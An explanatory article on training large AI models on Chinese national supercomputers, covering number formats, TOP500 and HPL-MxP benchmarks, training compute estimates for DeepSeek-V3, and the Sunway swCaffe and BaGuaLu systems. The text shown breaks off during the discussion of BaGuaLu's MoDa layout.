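# Training large AI models on Chinese national supercomputers

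## Supercomputers, AI clusters and the arithmetic of training

China's national supercomputers are large, publicly funded computers that serve science, government and industry. Engineers built them for simulations, such as forecasting weather, modelling molecules and computing the flow of air around a wing. Since the late 2010s, Chinese research teams have also used several of them to train neural networks, the kind of program behind today's AI. The best-known attempt is BaGuaLu, a training system that ran on a Sunway supercomputer in 2022. The most recent work uses LineShine, a machine in Shenzhen that entered the TOP500 list of the world's fastest supercomputers in first place in June 2026 and kept that place in the November edition (TOP500, 2026). The subject interests people outside computer science because the United States limits China's access to the specialised chips that companies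 use to train large models. If supercomputers with Chinese processors could do the same work, those limits would have less effect. Whether they can depends on how supercomputers differ from clusters of those specialised chips and on how much arithmetic training takes.

The Ministry of Science and Technology approved the first national supercomputing centres, in Tianjin and Shenzhen, in 2009, and others followed in cities such as Changsha, Jinan, Guangzhou, Wuxi, Zhengzhou and Kunshan. Universities run some of them. Tsinghua University operates the Wuxi centre, which the ministry, Jiangsu Province and the city jointly funded, and Hunan University operates the one in Changsha. Most of the centres have used machines from three families. Sunway computers, which use Chinese-designed processors, are in Wuxi and Jinan. The National University of Defense Technology develops the Tianhe line, which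 the centres in Tianjin, Guangzhou and Changsha use. Sugon, formerly called Dawning, built Shenzhen's earlier machine, Nebulae, and supplied the Zhengzhou and Kunshan centres. The United States restricts exports to most of these centres through the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of organisations that may receive controlled goods only under licence.

### Two kinds of machine

Engineers rate supercomputers and AI clusters by how fast they do arithmetic. One addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers is a FLOP (floating-point operation), and FLOPS means FLOPs per second. A petaflops is 10^15 per second and an exaflops is 10^18. A FLOPS figure means little unless the number format is also given. FP64 uses 64 bits for each number and keeps about sixteen decimal digits, while FP32 uses 32 bits and keeps about seven. FP16 and BF16 both use 16 bits and keep two or three digits,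 but BF16 is less precise than FP16 and covers a much wider range. Shorter numbers need smaller circuits and less memory traffic, so a chip designed for them can do many more operations per second.

According to *HPL-MxP Benchmark* (Dongarra and Luszczek, 2025), models in physics, chemistry and biology require 64-bit accuracy for most of their data, whereas machine learning gets its results at 32 bits and, increasingly, fewer. A weather model advances the atmosphere through thousands of steps, and a rounding error in one step feeds into the next. Training adjusts a network's parameters with corrections that are already noisy, and most rounding error is too small to matter by comparison. Before training DeepSeek-V3, the language model used as the worked example below, the Chinese company DeepSeek tested an 8-bit format on two smaller models. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues,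 2025) reports that the relative accuracy loss against BF16 was below 0.25%, as long as the chip added up the products at higher precision.

AI chips exploit this tolerance. To decide whether an unfamiliar processor is an AI chip, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) looks for short number formats, circuits dedicated to multiplying matrices, fast memory, and a record of having trained a notable model. Graphics processors (GPUs) from the American company NVIDIA have all of these. The processors in the new Sunway machine, the successor to Sunway TaihuLight that the press calls OceanLight, are harder to classify. They work mainly as CPUs, the general-purpose processors of ordinary computers, but they handle 16-bit numbers, and the machine ranked among the ten most powerful of its time. The paper includes the machine but notes some doubt.

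Memory and networks also differ. An AI accelerator keeps its working data in high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor, because its matrix circuits sit idle when data arrives too slowly. Some scientific machines have such memory, while others use slower, ordinary memory. In an AI cluster, very fast links connect small groups of chips, and slower links join the groups. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 NVIDIA H800 GPUs, eight to a server. According to Zhao and colleagues, each GPU exchanges data at about 160 gigabytes per second with others in its server and about 40 with GPUs in other servers. The network of a scientific supercomputer usually serves simulations in which each node (one of the machine's separate computers) models a patch of space and exchanges boundary values with the nodes that hold neighbouring patches.

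Supercomputers and AI clusters also run different software. Simulation codes are mostly written in Fortran or C++, with explicit messages between nodes. AI researchers work in frameworks such as PyTorch, which call libraries that NVIDIA and others have tuned for years. On a Chinese processor with its own instruction set, someone has to write the matrix routines, the communication library and the link to the framework before training can start. A national centre also divides its supercomputer's time among many users, while an AI company may give a whole cluster to one model for weeks.

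Spending on AI supercomputers has shifted to companies. Pilz and colleagues estimate that companies' share of the world's AI supercomputing rose from about 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. They estimate hardware costs of $7 billion for Colossus, a 200,000-chip cluster owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, and $600 million each for Frontier and El Capitan, the most expensive government machines.

### What a TOP500 rank measures

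The TOP500 list ranks computers by High Performance Linpack (HPL), a test in which the machine solves n linear equations in n unknowns to FP64 accuracy. The score is the operation count, fixed at (2/3)n³ + (3/2)n², divided by the running time. It measures sustained performance, the rate a program achieves while running. Peak performance is the theoretical rate if every arithmetic unit worked in every cycle. El Capitan, the American machine that LineShine displaced, has an FP64 peak of 2.82 exaflops and sustained 1.81 exaflops on HPL, or 64% of its peak, in the June table of TOP500 (2026).

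HPL measures performance in the wrong number format for training. Pilz and colleagues compare Microsoft's Eagle, which contains NVIDIA H100 GPUs, with Japan's Fugaku, which has no GPUs. Their HPL scores are close, at 0.56 exaflops for Eagle and 0.44 for Fugaku, but in 8-bit arithmetic Eagle's peak is 29 exaflops, nearly seven times Fugaku's 4.3. HPL also demands little of the network, because solving a large dense system of equations requires a great deal of arithmetic for each number sent between nodes, while training often requires less.

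The list also omits most large AI clusters, because submission is voluntary and running HPL takes time that a company could spend on training. Pilz and colleagues estimate that El Capitan had only 22% of the computing performance of Colossus in March 2025. In Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026), Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California's Institute for Global Conflict and Cooperation said that LineShine would miss the top five if the big cloud companies entered their systems.

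A second test, HPL-MxP, is closer to AI work. The machine first solves the equations roughly, by splitting the matrix into two triangular factors in 16-bit arithmetic. It then refines the answer step by step in FP64 until it is as accurate as HPL requires. The score is the operation count used in HPL divided by the total time, including refinement. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) reports that El Capitan reaches 16.7 exaflops on this test, 9.2 times its HPL score. LineShine, which ranks first on HPL, comes fourth.

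The supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood points out in a technical note, *HPL-MxP*, that the rough factorisation takes almost all the time in very large runs of the benchmark, so the score effectively measures the speed of the chip's low-precision matrix circuits. The test matrices are also easy and need less communication than HPL's. Halving the precision roughly doubles the score for the same problem, and the organisers set 16 bits as the minimum after 8-bit entries began to appear in late 2025. A high HPL-MxP score is therefore good evidence that a machine has fast 16-bit arithmetic, but it does not show whether the memory and network can supply data fast enough to make full use of it during training.

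### One training step and what it keeps in memory

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and training teaches it to predict the next one. The model stores what it learns in its parameters, or weights, most of which are arranged in large matrices. Training repeats one step many thousands of times, each time with a new batch of text.

In the forward pass, the computer multiplies each token's list of numbers by the weight matrices of each layer in turn and ends with a prediction. It compares the prediction with the real next token and computes the loss, a measure of the error. The backward pass runs through the layers in reverse and computes a gradient for every weight, which is how much a small change in that weight would alter the loss. The optimizer then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The usual optimizer, Adam, keeps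 two running averages per weight, one of past gradients and one of their squares, and uses them to set the size of each move.

All of this takes up memory. A common recipe needs 16 bytes for every parameter:

| Held in memory | Format | Bytes per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Weights used in the two passes | BF16 | 2 |
| Gradients | BF16 | 2 |
| Accurate master copy of the weights | FP32 | 4 |
| Adam's average of gradients | FP32 | 4 |
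| Adam's average of squared gradients | FP32 | 4 |

The master copy is there because a single update is often too small to register in a 16-bit number. Training also needs memory for the activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass, which must stay available until the backward pass has used them. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, so at 16 bytes each it would need 10.7 terabytes before counting activations. An H800 holds 80 gigabytes, so this would take 135 of them. Teams find ways to reduce the memory needed. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) already had to replace Adam with an optimizer that uses less memory for their models above a billion parameters.

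### Dividing the work

The simplest way to use many nodes is data parallelism. Suppose four nodes each hold a complete copy of a small model and process different sentences. For one particular weight, they compute gradients of 2, 4, 6 and 8. The nodes combine these in an all-reduce, which gives every node the same result, in this case the average, 5. All four then make the same update, so their copies stay identical. The traffic per step depends on the number of parameters, not the amount of text, so a bigger batch requires less communication per sentence processed.

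A model too large for one node has to be split across chips. Tensor parallelism splits individual matrices, and the chips then exchange partial results within every layer. DeepSeek avoided it in training because the H800, a version of the H100 that NVIDIA made to satisfy US rules, has slower links inside the server. Pipeline parallelism assigns consecutive layers to each group of chips and passes the batch along in small portions. Some chips wait while the pipeline fills and drains. DeepSeek measured a training step on 2,048 GPUs at 19.9 seconds, including 2.1 seconds of this waiting and 0.3 seconds for the optimizer.

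Expert parallelism is used with mixture-of-experts (MoE) models. An ordinary, dense model uses all its weights for every token. An MoE layer contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a small router that picks one or a few of them for each token. The model can therefore store far more parameters than it uses for any one token. DeepSeek-V3 stores 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion, called its active parameters, for each token.

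The four nodes from the earlier example, now called A to D, each hold one expert and start with four tokens. The router assigns A's tokens to experts, so that A keeps one, sends two to C and sends one to D. The other nodes also send their tokens to the assigned experts. This exchange, in which every node can send different data to every other node, is called an all-to-all. After the experts do their arithmetic, a second all-to-all returns the results to the nodes the tokens came from. If too many tokens go to the expert on C, the other three nodes stand idle until C has finished, so training includes some method of spreading tokens evenly. The layers outside the experts usually run in data parallel, so one training step involves both data-parallel and all-to-all communication.

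An all-to-all strains a network more than an all-reduce does because it recurs in every MoE layer, in both the forward and backward passes, and because the number of separate flows grows with the square of the number of participants, from 12 for four nodes to 4,032 for 64. Zhao and colleagues describe a case with 256 experts on 64 GPUs in eight servers, with four experts on each GPU. DeepSeek-V3 sends each token to eight of the 256 experts, plus one that all tokens share. If the eight are in different servers, the token's data has to cross the slow network between servers eight times. To reduce this traffic, DeepSeek limited the router to experts in at most four servers for each token. The data is sent only once to each server, where fast internal links distribute it to the chosen experts. Even so, communication took up as many as 20 of the computing blocks on each GPU during training.

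Zhao and colleagues estimated how link speed affects running the finished model, which involves the same exchange. With 32 tokens per device, the two all-to-alls of one layer take at least 121 microseconds over links of 50 gigabytes per second, and about 7 microseconds over the 900-gigabyte-per-second links of NVIDIA's newer 72-GPU racks. NVIDIA states that leading models have converged on MoE and that communication increasingly limits their training. NVIDIA has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells networks as well as chips, but DeepSeek, a customer, redesigned its model because of the same limit.

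### Counting the arithmetic

A short rule gives the total. In the forward pass each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N FLOP per token. The backward pass costs about twice as much, because each matrix requires two further products, one for the gradients of its weights and one for the error signal to the layer below. That makes 6N per token, and for D tokens

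training compute ≈ 6 × N × D.

Kaplan and colleagues derived the rule this way, and *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) gives it as the common approximation. For a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, N is the number of active parameters, since the other experts do not process the token. Those experts still take up memory, so an MoE model can need little arithmetic but a lot of hardware.

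DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. The rule gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A machine that sustained one exaflops would need 3.3 million seconds, about 38 days. The rule leaves out the part of the attention mechanism (the comparison of each token with earlier ones) that grows with the length of the text. Zhao and colleagues count 250 billion FLOP per token, compared with 222 billion under the rule, which would bring the time to 43 days, a small difference for judging a supercomputer.

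That calculation depends mainly on the sustained speed. Model FLOPs utilisation (MFU) is the share of a machine's peak speed that goes into the arithmetic the model requires. DeepSeek's cluster reached 38.9%, or 43.7% under a looser way of counting attention. Both figures are relative to the BF16 peak, although much of the arithmetic ran in an 8-bit format in which the chip's peak is twice as high, so the format should be given with an MFU figure, just as with a FLOPS figure. At 273 billion tokens a day, the cluster needed 54 days to process the 14.8 trillion tokens.

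A machine with a 16-bit peak of one exaflops would take 95 days to train this model at an MFU of 40% and just over two years at 5%. Sustaining one exaflops in training it takes about 2,600 of DeepSeek's H800 GPUs. It takes roughly 600 of NVIDIA's newer GB300s, for which the company reports 1,648 teraflops (trillions of operations per second) per GPU on the same model.

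## Sunway TaihuLight: the first deep learning software for a Sunway machine

Sunway TaihuLight, at the national centre in Wuxi, led the TOP500 list from June 2016 until June 2018. It has 40,960 nodes, each with one Chinese-designed SW26010 processor, and an FP64 peak of 125 petaflops. By 2019, researchers at Tsinghua University and the Wuxi centre had written two pieces of software for training neural networks on it. swDNN is a library of fast routines for the layers that need the most computation, and swCaffe is a complete training framework. The researchers mostly ran photo-classification networks that were tiny by today's standards. Their work first exposed the difficulties of training on a Sunway machine.

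### The processor

*The Sunway TaihuLight supercomputer* (Fu, Liao and colleagues, 2016) describes a chip with four identical core groups. Each group has 64 compute cores in an eight-by-eight grid, a management core that hands out the work, and 8 GB of main memory. The whole chip has an FP64 peak of 3.06 teraflops and can read its memory at 136 gigabytes per second.

Every compute core also has 64 KB of local memory on the chip, enough for about 8,000 FP64 numbers. On the SW26010 the programmer has to decide what to copy into this memory and when, whereas in most processors a cache automatically keeps recently used data close to the core. Software can imitate a cache, but Fu and colleagues say that the performance of this approach is low and that most programs need manual control.

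Memory speed is the chip's main weakness for neural networks. In *swCaffe*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2019) measured about 28 gigabytes per second for each core group, which can do 742 billion operations per second. The cores therefore have to perform 26.5 operations for every byte they fetch to stay fully busy. The figure is below 15 for NVIDIA's K40m, a GPU from 2013. Multiplying two m-by-m matrices in FP32 takes 2m³ operations and moves 12m² bytes, or m/6 operations per byte, so m has to be about 160 before the arithmetic units are fully busy. Many layers in networks of the time used smaller matrices.

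Shorter number formats did not help. The chip's vector units process four numbers at a time in both FP32 and FP64, and Fang, Fu and colleagues (2017) write in *swDNN* that neither single nor half precision offers an easy gain in speed. FP32 can even be slower. The cores can send each other only FP64 numbers, so swCaffe, which stores its data in FP32, has to convert numbers before and after sending them. In *Scaling the Training of Recurrent Neural Networks on Sunway TaihuLight Supercomputer*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2019) put the chip's FP32 speed at about 60% of its FP64 speed. By comparison, a K40m is three times as fast in FP32 as in FP64.

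### Fitting a convolution to 64 cores

swDNN was written for convolutional networks, the standard design for image recognition at the time. A convolution slides a small filter, such as a three-by-three square of weights, across an image. At each position it multiplies the weights by the pixels underneath and adds up the products. The input has several channels, which are the three colours in the first layer and learned features in later ones, and each filter produces one output channel. According to Fang, Fu and colleagues, convolutions take over 90% of the computing time in most such networks.

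The team's performance model predicts that the cores would reach 0.32% of their peak if they read every number directly from main memory. swDNN therefore copies data into local memory in blocks. A core group received about 4 gigabytes per second when the data came in 32-byte pieces and 32 gigabytes per second when it came in 4,096-byte pieces, so the team rearranged the images in memory to let each copy read one long stretch. While the cores work on one block, the next one loads into a second buffer.

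The remaining computation is a matrix product of weights and pixels. swDNN splits both matrices into 64 parts and gives each core one part of each, so no two cores store the same data. Each core then needs the weights held by the other cores in its row and the pixels held by the other cores in its column, which it can get over the chip's fast direct links along rows and columns.

A grid of four cores can illustrate the method. Suppose the weight matrix has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), the pixel matrix has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and each core holds the number at its own position in both. The top-left core has to compute 1×5 + 2×7 but holds only the 1 and the 5. In the first step, the two left-hand cores send their weights, 1 and 3, along their rows, and the two top cores send their pixels, 5 and 6, down their columns. The top-left core computes 1×5 = 5, and the bottom-right core computes 3×6 =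 18. In the second step, the right-hand cores send their weights, 2 and 4, and the bottom cores send their pixels, 7 and 8. The top-left core adds 2×7 to get 19, and the bottom-right core adds 4×8 to get 50. The real grid takes eight steps, and the method cuts traffic to main memory by almost a factor of ten.

The last gain came from reordering instructions. A compute core can start an arithmetic instruction and a memory instruction in the same cycle if they do not depend on each other. The original inner loop took 26 cycles for 16 multiply-and-add instructions. The Sunway compiler could not improve on this, so the team rearranged the assembly code themselves and cut the loop to 17 cycles.

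The Next Platform (2016) reported that an early version of the library, which Haohuan Fu of the Wuxi centre presented in June 2016, ran convolutions at around 30% of peak. The 2017 version reached 1.6 teraflops, or 54% of peak. Across more than 100 configurations, it was 1.91 to 9.75 times as fast as a K40m running NVIDIA's library.

That comparison favors the Sunway chip because the team made it in FP64, a format that few people would choose for training and in which the K40m has a peak of only 1.43 teraflops. In *Optimizing convolutional neural networks on the sunway TaihuLight supercomputer*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2018) report that their library was 3.6 times as fast as the K40m in FP64 but only about half as fast in FP32. The Next Platform also pointed out that the K40 was already a weak baseline compared with NVIDIA's newer Pascal chips.

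### swCaffe on one processor

Caffe was a widely used open-source framework for training neural networks, written for servers with GPUs. swCaffe, which the Wuxi researchers first presented in 2018, keeps Caffe's interface and replaces the code underneath.

swCaffe has two methods for convolutions. One copies patches of the image into one large matrix and runs an ordinary matrix product, which works for any layer but adds a lot of memory traffic. The other, swDNN's method, avoids the copying but slows down badly when a layer has fewer than 64 channels. For each layer where both are possible, swCaffe tries them during the first two training steps and keeps the faster one. Some layers are still slow. In VGG-16, an image classifier, the forward pass of the first layer, which has three input channels, ran at 5.3 gigaflops per core group, under 1% of peak. A middle layer with 256 channels reached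 416 gigaflops, or 56%.

Fang, Li and colleagues timed complete training of five image networks on a single processor of each kind:

| Network | 12-core Intel CPU (images/s) | NVIDIA K40m (images/s) | SW26010 (images/s) | SW26010 relative to K40m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 12.0 | 79.3 | 94.2 | 119% |
| VGG-16 | 1.1 | 13.8 | 6.2 | 45% |
| VGG-19 | 1.1 | 11.2 | 5.5 | 49% |
| GoogLeNet | 4.9 | 66.1 | 15.0 | 23% |
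| ResNet-50 | 2.0 | 25.5 | 5.6 | 21% |

The SW26010 beat the K40m GPU only on AlexNet, because the GPU spent over 40% of its time waiting for images from the server's main memory, whereas the Sunway cores read images directly from main memory. The SW26010 did worst on GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, whose layers have fewer channels and so do less arithmetic on each byte. The team found that memory bandwidth limited the chip for most of its training time, although programmers usually thought of training as limited by arithmetic.

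Based on its layer sizes, VGG-16 needs about 93 billion FLOP per image for the forward and backward passes. At 6.2 images per second, the processor therefore sustained 0.58 teraflops, an MFU of 19%, compared with the 54% that swDNN had reached on convolutions alone. By the same calculation, the K40m reached about 30% of its FP32 peak.

These are historical results. Each H800 in the cluster that trained DeepSeek-V3 sustained about 385 teraflops, more than 600 times as much, though it ran a different kind of model and used shorter number formats.

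### Exchanging gradients and reading images

swCaffe uses data parallelism. Within each node, the four core groups each process a quarter of the images, and one of them averages their gradients before the all-reduce across nodes.

TaihuLight's network makes an efficient all-reduce difficult. Each supernode has 256 nodes connected by full-speed links, but when all of them send data to another supernode at once, each gets about a quarter of that speed. Messages also take a long time to start, which rules out the popular method of passing gradients around a ring, because the number of steps grows with the number of nodes. The machine's standard all-reduce routine did not account for supernodes, and it ran the additions on the slow management cores.

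Fang, Li and colleagues chose a method that needs only 20 steps for 1,024 nodes. The nodes form pairs, and each node sends its partner half of its gradients and adds the half it receives to its own copy. It then exchanges a quarter with a new partner, an eighth with another, and so on, until every node holds the finished sum for one small part. The nodes then repeat the steps in reverse to distribute the finished parts to everyone. The exchanges at the beginning and end are by far the largest, and with the usual numbering of nodes they are also the ones that cross between supernodes.

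The team renumbered the nodes so that the large exchanges stay within a supernode and only the smallest go between supernodes. By their formulas, with 1,024 nodes in four supernodes, each node then sends 3/1,024 of its gradients to other supernodes in the first half of the procedure, down from three quarters. For ResNet-50, which has 97.7 megabytes of gradients, that is 0.3 megabytes instead of 73. swCaffe also packs the gradients of all layers into one long message and sums them on the compute cores.

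All nodes share one file system, which by default put each file on a single group of disks, so a thousand nodes reading the same training images would have queued for the same disks. The team split the training file into 256-megabyte blocks and spread them over 32 groups of disks. A batch of 256 images takes up about 192 megabytes, so it is stored on at most two groups. With 1,024 readers, no group serves more than 64 at a time. Each node also fetches its next batch while it trains on the current one.

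On 1,024 nodes, or 2.5% of the machine, ResNet-50 trained 828 or 928 times as fast as on one node, depending on the batch size. AlexNet has more than twice as many parameters and needs less arithmetic per image, so communication took a larger share of its training time. It trained 715 times as fast with 256 images per node but only 410 times as fast with 64, when communication took 60% of the time. This was good scaling for the period, but each node was slow. At the higher ResNet-50 speed, the 1,024 nodes processed about 5,200 images per second, which about 200 K40m cards could match if they lost no time to communication.

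### Translation models and the limits of adding nodes

Li and colleagues extended the software to recurrent networks, which process text one word at a time and were the usual design for machine translation before today's language models. Their first version took 66.8 seconds per training step. Over 90% of that time went to two simple kinds of layer that compute exponentials, because the Sunway mathematics library looked up values in a table in main memory. The team replaced the table with a short formula that the cores could evaluate in local memory, which cut the step to 8.3 seconds, compared with 0.71 seconds on an NVIDIA TITAN X.

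The example shows how much training speed depended on hand-written code. One operation that earlier networks had barely used made training eight times slower, and someone had to find and rewrite it. *Towards Optimized Tensor Code Generation for Deep Learning on Sunway Many-Core Processor* (2019) describes an attempt to have a compiler generate such code.

The translation software ran on up to 800 nodes, where it was 580 times as fast as on one node for the simplest model. Since a TITAN X was nearly 12 times as fast as a Sunway processor, 800 nodes did the work of about 50 of these GPUs. Each node processed 80 sentences per step, so adding nodes made the batches larger, which made the model worse. It scored 30.0 on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, with 10 nodes, 29.9 with 100 and 28.0 with 800. Beyond 400 nodes, adding more did not make the score rise faster per step. The machine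 had to use many processors because each was slow, but data parallelism alone could not make good use of them all.

### What large language models would have required

Even the whole of TaihuLight was too slow to train a large language model. Its 40,960 nodes would need ten months to train DeepSeek-V3 at their theoretical peak, and more than four years at the 19% of that peak that one processor achieved on VGG-16. The most obvious missing feature was fast 16-bit arithmetic. A 256-bit vector unit can hold sixteen 16-bit numbers instead of four FP64 numbers, which could have quadrupled the peak.

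Faster arithmetic alone would have left the cores waiting even longer for data. The cores also needed more bandwidth to main memory, and more local memory to hold larger blocks of data, which allow more operations on each byte fetched.

Memory capacity was also a limit. At 16 bytes per parameter, the weights, gradients and optimizer state of a two-billion-parameter model fill a node's 32 GB, leaving no room for activations. One of the translation models already needed about 30 GB with just ten sentences per step. Anything larger would have to be split across nodes, which swCaffe did not do. With more memory per node, a model could be split into fewer pieces. The new Sunway machine's processor has 96 GB of main memory, 256 KB of local memory per core and useful half-precision arithmetic, according to *Closing the "Quantum Supremacy" Gap* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2021).

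## BaGuaLu: fitting a mixture-of-experts model to the new Sunway machine

In April 2022 a team from Tsinghua University, Alibaba's DAMO Academy, Zhejiang Lab and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence presented BaGuaLu, a system for training mixture-of-experts (MoE) models on nearly all of the new Sunway machine. *BAGUALU* (Ma, He et al., 2022) reports training a 14.5-trillion-parameter model at over one exaflops in mixed precision. The run used 96,000 nodes with 390 cores each, or more than 37 million cores in total.

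An MoE model needs a lot of memory relative to its arithmetic, which suits this machine. A Sunway node has 96 GB of memory and a 16-bit peak of 55.3 teraflops. The A100, NVIDIA's leading GPU at the time, has 40 or 80 GB and a peak of 312 teraflops, so the Sunway node has at least six times as much memory per teraflop. Moving data was harder. In a companion article, *Challenges and Measures for Efficient Training of Trillion-Parameter Pre-Trained Models*, Ma, Zhai and colleagues (2022) list the main problems as dividing the work, storing the data, choosing number formats and balancing the load.

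### The machine and its processor

Most public information about the new Sunway machine comes from papers by people who have used it, and accounts differ on some details. Liu and colleagues used 107,520 processors in their largest run, while Zhu, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *Enabling and Scaling the HPCG Benchmark on the Newest Generation Sunway Supercomputer*, used 108,960. The Next Platform's *How China Made An Exascale Supercomputer Out Of Old 14 Nanometer Tech* places the machine in Wuxi, but Lockwood, in *New Sunway*, thinks it may be in Qingdao. A smaller prototype with the same processor is in Jinan, according to *Scalability and efficiency challenges for the exascale supercomputing system* by He, Chen and colleagues (2023), who work at the National Research Center of Parallel Computer Engineering and Technology, which develops the Sunway computers.

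The processor, the SW26010-Pro, keeps the basic design of TaihuLight's chip but has six core groups instead of four. The Next Platform reports that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC makes the chip with a 14-nanometre process, which was well behind the most advanced processes of 2022.

| | SW26010 (TaihuLight) | SW26010-Pro (new machine) |
|---|---|---|
| Cores | 260 | 390 |
| FP64 peak | 3.06 teraflops | 14.03 teraflops |
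| 16-bit peak | no useful gain over FP64 | 55.30 teraflops |
| Width of a compute core's vector unit | 256 bits | 512 bits |
| Local memory per compute core | 64 KB | 256 KB |
| Main memory per node | 32 GB | 96 GB |
| Main memory bandwidth | 136 GB/s | 307 GB/s |

The peak figures follow from the vector width and the clock speed. Tom's Hardware's *China's secretive Sunway Pro CPU quadruples performance over its predecessor* gives a clock speed of 2.25 GHz for the compute cores. A 512-bit vector unit holds eight FP64 numbers and can multiply and add all eight in one cycle, which counts as 16 operations, so 384 compute cores reach 13.8 teraflops. The management cores can account for the remaining 0.2 teraflops. The same unit holds 32 numbers of 16 bits, which gives 64 operations per cycle and 55.3 teraflops.

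By this logic FP32 should run at 27.6 teraflops, and Lockwood lists both that figure and the 14.03 teraflops given in the BaGuaLu paper. *Validating quantum-supremacy experiments with exact and fast tensor network contraction* (2022), by a separate group of users, also gives 14 teraflops for FP32. If the lower figure is right, FP32 uses less memory than FP64 but is no faster at arithmetic, and only the 16-bit formats make full use of the chip.

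Memory bandwidth grew half as much as FP64 speed. To reach their 16-bit peak, the cores have to perform 180 operations for every byte they fetch. By the earlier reasoning about matrix products, square 16-bit matrices need about 540 rows and columns to keep the arithmetic units fully occupied. The larger local memories make this feasible, since the 64 compute cores of one group have a combined 16 MB, enough for three 16-bit matrices of 1,600 rows and columns. The 40 GB A100 has a similar balance, at about 200 operations per byte, but the Sunway chip is five to six times slower in both arithmetic and memory access.

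Operations that do little arithmetic for each byte they move cannot benefit from the chip's high peak. Adding two lists of 16-bit numbers moves six bytes for each addition, which limits the whole chip to 51 gigaflops, or 0.09% of its peak. A language model performs many such operations between its matrix products. The problem is worse for simulations. In *TensorMD*, Chen, Ouyang and colleagues (2023) calculate that the chip needs about 43 FP64 operations per byte to reach its peak, compared with about three on Japan's Fugaku. On HPCG, a benchmark that depends heavily on memory, Zhu and colleagues reached 5.91 petaflops on the new Sunway machine, about 0.4% of its FP64 peak. A version of their program that broke the benchmark's rules by not storing the matrix ran 4.67 times as fast.

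The network again groups nodes into supernodes of 256, so BaGuaLu's 96,000 nodes fill 375 of them. When all nodes send data to other supernodes at once, each gets 3/16 (about 19%) of its full network speed, compared with about 25% on TaihuLight.

### One process for six core groups

Each core group has its own memory controller and 16 GB of main memory. The obvious way to program the chip is to run one process on each of its six core groups, as Zhu and colleagues did when they ran 653,760 processes across the machine. For a large neural network, however, 16 GB is too little for some layers, and each exchange has six times as many participants as with one process per chip. An all-to-all among 576,000 processes has 36 times as many separate flows as one among 96,000.

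BaGuaLu runs one process per node, which controls all six core groups and their 96 GB of memory. *Validating quantum-supremacy experiments* also uses one process per node to get the full memory. He et al. describe a similar arrangement for looking up the lists of numbers that represent tokens and for multiplying batches of matrices, both of which need far more memory than one core group has. One management core takes over the memory of the entire processor, and the software divides the calculation among the compute cores of all the groups.

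The cores then need fast access to memory throughout the chip. BaGuaLu routes transfers through the compute cores on the diagonal of each eight-by-eight grid, where every row and column has exactly one such core. These diagonal cores exchange long blocks of data with main memory, and the links between cores carry the data to and from the other cores.

The detour takes little time because the links inside a core group are much faster than main memory. *Lifetime-based Optimization for Simulating Quantum Circuits on a New Sunway Supercomputer* (2022) gives a peak of more than 800 gigabytes per second for transfers between cores in the same group, compared with 51.2 for transfers to main memory. Using fewer cores for memory access also allows longer transfers. If 64 cores each need 512 bytes, the eight diagonal cores can fetch 4,096 bytes each. On TaihuLight, transfers of 4,096 bytes were eight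 times as fast as transfers of 32 bytes.

The BaGuaLu team measured how fast the cores could load data at each stage of this work. The rate started at 0.24 gigabytes per second, at which reading a node's 96 GB once would take almost seven minutes. It rose to 45.3, then 169.1 and finally 240.2 gigabytes per second, at which the same read would take 0.4 seconds. The final rate was 78% of the theoretical maximum, compared with the 73% that Zhu and colleagues reached with their carefully tuned version of HPCG.

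Faster memory access helps only if the code for each operation uses it, so the team wrote more than 60,000 lines of operator code by hand. Operators are the basic calculations, such as matrix products and activation functions, that a framework like PyTorch combines to build a model.

Some of the work on Sunway is reusable. He et al. describe a newer SWDNN library, with FP32 and FP16 versions of common operations, and SWPyTorch, which calls this library in place of PyTorch's own routines. They also adapted Megatron, NVIDIA's software for training large language models, for the machine.

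### MoDa and the links between supernodes

BaGuaLu divides a model among nodes using a method called MoDa, which combines expert parallelism with data parallelism. If the nodes are pictured as a grid, each row holds one complete set of experts, divided among its nodes, which exchange tokens through all-to-alls. The nodes in a column hold the same experts, process different text and combine their gradients through all-reduces.

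The team also had to decide where in the machine to place the rows and columns. For example, a machine might have two supernodes, X and Y, with two nodes each, and train a model with two experts. If both nodes in X hold expert 1 and both nodes in Y hold expert 2, the experts' gradients stay within a supernode, but a token in X that needs expert 2 has to travel to Y. If each supernode holds both experts, tokens stay within their supernode, but the experts' gradients have to travel between X and Y.

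Ma and colleagues compare the two layouts with a simple formula:

communication time = all-to-all traffic ÷ its bandwidth + all-reduce traffic ÷ its bandwidth

Let the bandwidth be 1 within a supernode and 3/16 between supernodes, and let the all-reduces carry 16 times as much traffic as the all-to-alls.

| Location of the nodes that hold the same experts | All-to-all time | All-reduce time | Total |
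|---|---|---|---|
| Same supernode | 1 ÷ (3/16) = 5.3 | 16 ÷ 1 = 16 | 21.3 |
| Different supernodes | 1 ÷ 1 = 1 | 16 ÷ (3/16) = 85.3 | 86.3 |

Placing identical experts in the same supernode reduces the communication time by a factor of four. According to the formula, this layout is faster when the all-reduces carry more traffic than the all-to-alls, and slower when they carry less.

A ratio of 16 is plausible on a machine with so many nodes. All-reduce traffic depends on how many parameters a node holds, while all-to-all traffic depends on how many tokens it processes. Suppose a model represents each token by 4,096 numbers and each expert has 134 million weights, a typical size for that width. Suppose also that each node holds one expert per layer and each token goes to one expert. For each layer, a node then sends about 268 million numbers in the all-reduce and 16,384 numbers per token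 in the four all-to-alls of the forward and backward passes. The ratio is 16 if the node processes 1,024 tokens per step.

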